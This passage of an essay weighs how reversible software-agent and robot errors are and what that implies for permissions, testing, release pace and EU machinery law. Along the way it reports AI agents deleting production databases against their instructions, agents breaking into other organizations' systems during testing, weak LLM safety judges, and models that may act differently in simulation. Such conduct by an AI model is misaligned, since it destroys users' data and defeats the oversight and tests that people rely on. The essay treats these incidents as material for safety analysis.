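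Delay makes even a reversible error harder to compensate for. A bank may be able to stop a wrong payment on the same day, but not after the recipient has spent the money. People also can't respond to an error until they know about it. Someone who knows that a robot has dropped a glass can keep a child away from the pieces, while a person whose password has leaked won't know to change it until they learn of the leak.

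Robots have the advantage in four of the six rows, because their errors usually reach fewer people, don't copy themselves, and are easier to see and quicker to discover. Their major disadvantage is that they can injure people directly.

### The reply that safeguards were missing

One could argue that the software cases resulted from bad engineering, which companies can correct. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) calls such deletions failures of tools rather than of agents. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database tools and so has an interest in this view, but what happened after the incidents supports it.

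Railway's control panel already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the interface that the PocketOS agent used did not. Within days, Railway added the same delay there, so customers can now reverse such a deletion. After the Replit incident, the company's chief executive announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. Grigorev added more backups, protection against deletion, and daily tests that the backups work. None of these measures requires a better model. The PocketOS agent ran a destructive command even though its instructions already prohibited them.

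A robot's maker can't add a similar delay before a dropped cup hits the floor, or restore the cup from a snapshot afterwards. Software deletions are therefore still easier to undo than robot errors, and the famous cases support this, since all three companies got their data back.

The reply is much weaker for disclosure and publication, because the available safeguards only work beforehand. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Isolation protects people as a fence around a robot does, by preventing contact. Once data has leaked, restoring a snapshot cannot make it private again, just as it cannot repair a broken cup.

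The available safeguards also help only if companies install them. OpenAI and Anthropic have more experience with AI agents than almost anyone, and their agents still broke into other organizations' systems. A small business that connects an agent to its customer records is unlikely to be more careful.

### Digital errors with physical effects

Another reply is that the worst software errors are so bad because they cause physical harm. Suppose an agent deletes a hospital's allergy records, and a backup restores them an hour later. If a doctor has given penicillin to an allergic patient in the meantime, the patient is still ill after the records are restored. If an agent disconnects part of a power grid, operators may be able to reconnect it within minutes, but someone who depends on an electric ventilator may already have died.

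This supports the view that physical harm is especially hard to undo. Software agents can also cause injuries when people and machines rely on information the agents changed, so lacking a body does not make them safe. In such cases, it matters most whether a system's errors can injure someone before anyone corrects them.

Some software errors cause serious, irreversible harm that is never physical. A person whose diagnosis is leaked can lose a job or a relationship without anyone's health being affected, so not every permanent software error is really a physical one.

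### Typical cases and worst cases

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of cases. People who stress that robot errors are harder to undo usually have typical errors in mind, such as a bad edit that a programmer reverses with Git and a broken cup that nobody can put back together. Software errors of this kind are clearly easier to undo. Karpathy and others who consider software just as dangerous are thinking of the worst errors, such as a leak that affects millions of people. At its worst, a software agent can harm many more people than a robot can, but a robot is more likely to kill or maim the person it harms.

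Both sides can be right about the same system, because its typical error can cost far less than its average error. Suppose that 9,999 of every 10,000 errors by a software agent cost $1 in labor to roll back, and the remaining one causes a leak that costs $10 million. The average cost is about $1,001 per error. Suppose also that 99,999 of every 100,000 errors by a home robot cost $20 in broken dishes, and the remaining one causes an injury that costs $1 million. The average cost is then about $30. With these invented figures, the typical software error costs one-twentieth as much as the typical robot error, but the average software error costs more than 30 times as much as the average robot error.

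## What irreversibility implies for autonomy, testing and deployment pace

Irreversibility alone can't support the argument's conclusion that robots need less autonomy, more testing and slower deployment than software agents, because some irreversible errors do little harm. For example, a robot can't undo burning a slice of toast, but few people would want it to ask permission before making toast.

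### What else a decision has to weigh

Whether to let a machine take an action depends on five quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the action goes wrong, *n* the number of people it would then harm, and *s* the loss to each of them if nobody repaired anything. Let *r* be the share of that loss that a repair removes, after subtracting the cost of the repair. The expected lasting loss is

*L* = *p* · *n* · *s* · (1 − *r*).

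The fifth quantity is *b*, the benefit people forgo if the machine does not act. Acting makes sense when *b* is larger than *L*. Irreversibility affects only *r*, so the other four quantities can easily outweigh it, as in these invented figures.

| Action | Chance of error | People harmed | Loss to each | Share repaired | Expected lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edits a program | 1 in 100 | 1 | $1,000 | 99.9% | $0.01 |
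| Robot carries a drinking glass | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | $10 | 0% | $0.01 |
| Robot carries a knife past a child | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | $1 million | 50% | $5 |
| Agent emails a customer file | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | $100 | 20% | $8 |

The expected loss is one cent for both the bad edit and the broken glass, even though a programmer can undo almost all of the edit and nobody can restore the glass. The knife wound can partly heal, but its expected loss is 500 times that of the glass. If carrying either object across the kitchen saves the owner 30 cents' worth of time, the robot should carry the glass and leave the knife. It could carry the knife after the child has left the room, so the owner loses very little if it refuses for now.

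To use the formula, someone must set a price on a child's injury, which many people would refuse to do. The formula also leaves out who gains and who loses, and the child at risk may be a visitor whose family gets nothing from the robot. Developers usually know less about *p* than about the formula's other numbers.

EU law already treats reversibility as one factor among several. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets out how officials decide which kinds of machine need stricter checks. They combine the probability of harm with its severity, "including the degree of reversibility of that harm". They also consider how many people the harm could affect, how often and how long people are exposed, and whether people can avoid it. The list does not include forgone benefits, so the lives a machine saves do not count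 in its favour there.

### Permission for actions instead of machines

A restaurant may let a new employee wash pans on the first day but not use the meat slicer for the first month. Owners can set a robot's permissions the same way, separately for each action. The robot acts alone where errors are easy to repair. Elsewhere it has to slow down, ask or refuse, each of which helps with different errors.

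Moving more slowly reduces harm that grows with speed, such as a bump or a spill, but does little about a knife tip, which can cut at low force. Asking a person helps when they know something the robot doesn't, such as which glass was a wedding present, and when the answer will still be valid once the robot moves. Refusing makes sense when an action could cause severe harm and its benefit is small or available in a safer way.

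| Action in the kitchen | Worst plausible error | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping the counter | A smear, or a spoon on the floor | Act alone |
| Carrying an ordinary glass, nobody near | A broken glass | Act alone, slowly |
| Carrying an heirloom glass | A loss that no replacement makes good | Ask first |
| Carrying any glass near a barefoot child | A cut foot | Wait, or take another route |
| Chopping with nobody within reach | A ruined carrot or a damaged board | Act alone within a fixed area |
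| Chopping when a child comes in | A severe cut | Stop and secure the knife |
| Handing a knife to a toddler | A severe cut | Refuse, whoever asks |

The last case comes from Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for the safety of AI in physical machines. They use it to show that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact. A robot could stay within every force limit while handing over the knife, and the injury would follow a moment later.

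Chopping appears twice in the table because the same movement needs a different permission once a child is in the room. Software agents have a similar problem. Sending a message may be harmless at the start of a job but leak private data after the agent has read some. Waghmare and Sufi therefore built a guard that treats any call able to send data out as irreversible once the agent has read something, unless the destination is on an approved list. They tested it by replaying recorded runs of an older model. In the 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action, the guard would have required approval for that action every time. A simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have caught 18.

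The guard would also have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 times per run, which a user could probably tolerate. The same policy would be far more annoying on a robot, because by default it requires approval for any action that can't be exactly undone. Nobody can exactly undo wiping a counter or slicing bread, so the robot would have to ask before each of them. Its owner would soon approve every request without reading it, including requests for dangerous actions. A workable policy for robots therefore has to take the severity of possible harm into account, if only to limit the number of requests.

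A harder objection, from Alt and colleagues, is that nobody can list in advance all the safe states of a kitchen with a child in it. A list of forbidden actions will always have gaps. Designers can instead list what the robot may do and have it ask about or refuse everything else, much as Waghmare and Sufi's system assigns unknown tools to its most restrictive class. But such a robot will refuse many harmless requests. On IS-Bench, a household safety test that Alt and colleagues cite, making models reason explicitly about safety made them safer but substantially less capable.

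A person or a system also has to recognize which class an action belongs to. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a study in which a language model acting as a safety judge missed nearly 83% of unsafe action sequences, either by calling them safe or by picking out the wrong step. It also reports that models that have learned to refuse dangerous requests in text refuse them less reliably when they control a robot. The paper recommends enforcing permissions in a layer that the model can't bypass. In a kitchen, that could be a person detector wired to stop the arm or a knife drawer that the gripper can't open.

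### Should the ladder of delegable work include severity?

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes a different scale for autonomy, based on how much responsibility a robot can reliably carry alone.

| Level | Responsibility | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1, primitive | A single skill, with a check of the result | Picking up a cup |
| L2, task | Several skills that together deliver a result | Making and serving coffee |
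| L3, workflow | Interdependent tasks with shared resources and timing | Preparing breakfast for four |
| L4, role | A standing duty that continues from day to day | Managing the household's breakfasts |

The paper adds two measures, the complexity of the work and the space it covers, which ranges from within arm's reach to a site with several buildings. According to the paper, today's robots handle primitives and tasks and are only beginning to handle workflows, in single-company demonstrations such as an hour of work in a laundry room. No robot in an unstructured setting has yet held a role without people stepping in to fix problems.

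The scale doesn't account for severity. Lifting a pan of hot oil is an L1 action and keeping a family's towels folded is an L4 role, but parents would be wise to trust a robot with the towels before the oil. Although the scale was meant to measure progress in robotics, not to set permissions, severity still matters because the paper defines progress by what people can trust a robot to do alone, and that trust depends on what happens when the robot fails.

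Higher levels of responsibility increase risk because the robot takes more actions with fewer human checks. At L4, for example, it decides for itself when to take out a knife. Suppose each use of the knife has a 1 in 100,000 chance of cutting someone. A single use on request is a small risk, but a robot that uses a knife five times every morning to make breakfast has about a 1.8% chance of cutting someone within a year.

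The two scales measure different things, so merging them into one ranking would lose information. Stating a level for each class of severity would be better. For example, a robot could be rated L4 for laundry and L2 for hot drinks, but not be permitted to handle knives. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* already asks developers who claim a level to state the scope, duration and complexity of the work. They could also state the worst harm that the permitted actions could cause.

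### Testing: what severity requires and what the medium adds

The more severe an error is, the rarer it has to be, and so the more trials developers need. How long each trial takes, what it costs and whether it can hurt anybody depend on whether it is physical or digital.

| Burden of testing | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Evidence that serious errors are very rare | Severity |
| Review by people outside the company | Severity |
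| Tests in which the surroundings keep moving | Medium |
| Resets by hand, with an operator at the emergency stop | Medium |
| New tests after repairs, wear or a change of gripper | Medium |
| New safety tests after each model update | Severity determines how many, the medium what they cost |

Some robots therefore need less testing than some software. If a towel-folding robot can do nothing worse than tear a towel, its owner might accept one torn towel in 1,000. By the rule of three, 3,000 folds without a tear would show that the robot meets that standard, and at two minutes each they take 100 hours. An agent that switches parts of a power grid might have to make fewer than one dangerous error in 10 million tasks, which requires 30 million trials without a dangerous error. If its developers can simulate the grid accurately and run 10,000 ten-minute trials at once, the test takes about 500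 hours, which is five times as long as the robot's test for 10,000 times as many trials.

Testing takes longest when an agent works in the physical world and its errors can cause severe harm. A robot that cares for a frail person needs as much evidence as the grid agent, but that evidence has to be collected in real time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* mentions a trial in which leading coding agents needed about 30 minutes with a robot arm for tasks that take a person 20 seconds.

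Robots and software agents both need to be tested with success checks that they cannot see. In one set of simulated robot tests, the agents' tools had been revealing whether a task was complete. When the testers removed that information, one system's average score fell from 83.2 to 63.5 and another's fell from 42.0 to 26.1.

### The value of waiting

Two economics papers from 1974 explain why it can be worth delaying an irreversible decision. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered choices such as whether to develop a wild valley. Because development can't be undone, a government that expects to learn more about the valley's worth should count the freedom to decide later as a benefit of waiting. Economists call this benefit option value. Claude Henry independently showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will commit to irreversible projects too often.

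Suppose a new robot has a 10% chance of having a hidden defect that would injure 1,000 people if the company released the robot to all customers. A full release would then lead to 100 expected injuries. In a pilot with 1% of customers, the defect would injure 10 people, so the expected number of injuries is one. If the pilot reveals the defect and the company fixes it before the full release, running the pilot first prevents 99 expected injuries.

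To find out whether that is worth the delay, let *p* be the chance of a defect, *H* the number of people it would injure at full release, and *q* the chance that the pilot reveals it. Let *m* be the length of the pilot in months and *v* the number of injuries per month that the robots would prevent if everyone had one. The pilot postpones 99% of the release, so it postpones 99% of the benefit as well as 99% of the harm. That share cancels out, and the pilot is worthwhile when

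*p* · *q* · *H* > *v* · *m*.

If the pilot is certain to reveal the defect, the figures above make the left side 100. A six-month pilot is then worthwhile unless the robots would prevent more than about 17 injuries a month.

The pilot's value comes entirely from learning, so waiting without collecting evidence has no option value. If *q* is zero, the pilot only postpones the same injuries. A defect that would injure 1,000 people at full release is almost certain to injure someone in the pilot, but one that would injure 50 has only a 39% chance of doing so.

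The calculation also assumes that nobody can stop a full release in time. A company can't undo injuries, but it can partly reverse a release by switching the robots off. If the defect caused its 1,000 injuries evenly over 100 days and the company stopped every robot after 5 days, there would be 50 injuries. With the 10% chance of a defect, that is 5 expected injuries instead of 100, which makes the case for the pilot much weaker. If the company took 56 days, as Waymo did to finish correcting its school bus fault, the expected number would be 56.

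Stopping home robots may take longer than stopping a web service. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down a fleet can mean sending people to many homes, hospitals and warehouses. A permanent network connection would make shutdown faster but would weaken security and privacy somewhat.

### The cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, makes the opposing case. It compares allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Across hundreds of scenarios for how quickly the cars spread and improved, early release saved more lives in nearly all cases over the shorter term and in every case over the longer term. In some scenarios, the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives.

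The same reasoning applies on a small scale. Suppose human drivers in a region would kill 1,000 people a year, and the new cars replace all of those drivers. Releasing cars that are 10% safer, instead of waiting a decade for better ones, would save 100 lives a year, or 1,000 over the decade. If the cars also improve steadily from 10% to 90% safer during that decade, partly because they are on the road, early release would save about 5,000.

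The comparison depends on knowing that the cars are 10% safer. Kalra and Paddock had calculated a year earlier that establishing this takes billions of miles of driving. A regulator who can't tell whether a car is 10% safer or 10% more dangerous can't expect to save lives by hurrying, and has something to gain from a pilot.

The two arguments fit the same formula at different times. Early on, a serious hidden defect is plausible and each month of testing reveals a lot, so the left side is large. Once the evidence shows that the machines are safer, *p* has shrunk and each month of delay does measurable harm. Waymo's robotaxis seem to have reached that stage on the roads where they drive. The company's published figures imply about three fewer injury crashes for every million miles its cars drive in place of people, so delay on those roads means more injuries. New roads and new software versions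 may still need their own pilots.

The argument of *The Enemy of Good* is currently weak for household robots. Nobody has shown that a robot does housework more safely than a person, and for most chores the main benefit is free time. If 100,000 robots would each save an hour a day, delaying them by a year would lose people 36.5 million hours. That loss matters, but a home robot company would be weighing it against injuries, some of them to people who never wanted the robot, while a car company can weigh lives saved against lives lost.

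Delaying household robots could lead to injuries as well as lost time when a chore is dangerous for the person who does it now. A robot that changes a light bulb for an 85-year-old saves them a climb up a stepladder, and one that helps a disabled person out of bed may prevent a fall. A faulty robot could also hurt these owners most, so they have good reason to want both early access and careful trials.

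A company can avoid much of the conflict by deciding separately how fast to release each skill. It can release towel folding to everyone and serving hot drinks to a pilot group this year, and leave handling knives for later. Most households would then get most of the benefit without waiting for the most dangerous skill.

### Three positions on pace

Sergey Levine, who argues that many physical errors are correctable, favors gradually expanding what robots do while keeping people involved. In Patel's interview, Levine compares robots with coding assistants, which at first completed a few lines and took on larger jobs as they improved. A robot might start by making coffee and eventually run the coffee shop. A company can release a robot sooner if it defines the job more narrowly. Levine expects a person and a robot together to do better than either alone, partly because the person wants the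 job to succeed and will help. At Physical Intelligence, robots could learn something from spoken instructions such as "pick up the cup" once the model was competent enough to follow them.

This position fits the option value argument, since each small release produces evidence before the next. Its weak point is the person in the loop. Alt and colleagues recall an old finding that people lose the practical understanding they need to control a process once a machine does it for them. Someone who has watched a robot make coffee correctly 500 times is also unlikely to watch closely the next time.

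A stricter position is that robots should stay out of homes until their makers have proved them safe. Alt and colleagues do not call for this, but they give the main arguments for it: physical harm is often irreversible, the list of safe states is never complete, and realistic tests are slow and sometimes unethical to run. They also expect advanced models to recognize a simulation and behave differently in it, which would make simulated tests less trustworthy. Rodney Brooks's warning about the energy in a falling humanoid also supports the stricter position.

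Taken literally, the demand is impossible to meet, because showing that serious injuries are rare takes tens of millions of hours of operation, which a company can collect only in homes. A more practical version would require advance proof of what engineers can test, such as the arm's force and how the robot behaves when it loses power, and would restrict everything else until evidence comes in. This is close to Levine's position, except that an outside body would decide when to relax the restrictions, instead of the company.

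In a 2016 plan for Tesla, Elon Musk argued for releasing driver assistance quickly and improving it through software updates as the cars covered more miles. He wrote that the system, used correctly, was already much safer than a person driving alone, and that it would be "morally reprehensible" to delay it for fear of bad press or lawsuits. The argument of *The Enemy of Good* applies if that safety claim is right, but if it is wrong, thousands of customers encounter the error at the same time. Rapid release is easiest to defend when errors are mild and the company can stop the whole fleet within hours, conditions that fit a towel-folding robot better than a car.

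### What the law requires

In the European Union, the 2006 Machinery Directive applies until the Machinery Regulation replaces it on January 20, 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify the EU's AI rules, amended the regulation in July 2026 but left that date unchanged.

The regulation requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks before selling it, based on how severe and how likely injuries could be. They must consider foreseeable misuse and any behavior the machine is designed to develop as it learns. They must first try to remove hazards through design, then add protection against the remaining risks, and only then rely on warnings. For a home robot, that order favors building a light arm over printing a warning in the manual.

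New rules for autonomous mobile machines provide for a supervisor who can stop the machine, restart it or bring it to a safe position, according to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary by the farm machinery association CEMA. The machine also has to stay within a defined area, using physical borders or obstacle detection.

An outside body must assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform a safety function. This rule could cover a vision system that learns to detect people and stop the robot, but it does not cover a model that only plans the chores merely because that model is AI. Relatively few machines are currently likely to count as high-risk, according to a UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). Manufacturers still asked, in a *Joint industry position*, for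 a delay of at least 24 months to the outside assessment of these AI systems, which the Omnibus did not grant.

Under the Omnibus, the detailed AI duties for machinery will appear in the machinery rules instead of the EU's general AI law. These duties include risk management, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. The European Commission must write them into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks, says the aim is to reorganize these duties without removing them, but notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

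The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, so a home robot that counts as an appliance could be exempt. Its category of "substantial modification" covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so a planned over-the-air update seems to fall outside it, even if the update replaces the model that controls all of the robot's movements. The manufacturer must still correct, withdraw or recall machines that do not meet the safety requirements.

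Northern Ireland follows the EU's machinery rules. Great Britain has its own rules, from 2008, which the government intends to bring into line with the Machinery Regulation. Great Britain will continue to accept machines that meet the EU's requirements.

The United States relies more on action after products are sold. Carmakers certify their own vehicles and must report safety defects to NHTSA. Makers of consumer products have 24 hours to tell the federal product safety regulator about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Medical robots need clearance before sale, but federal law has no general clearance requirement for robots that fold laundry or cook.
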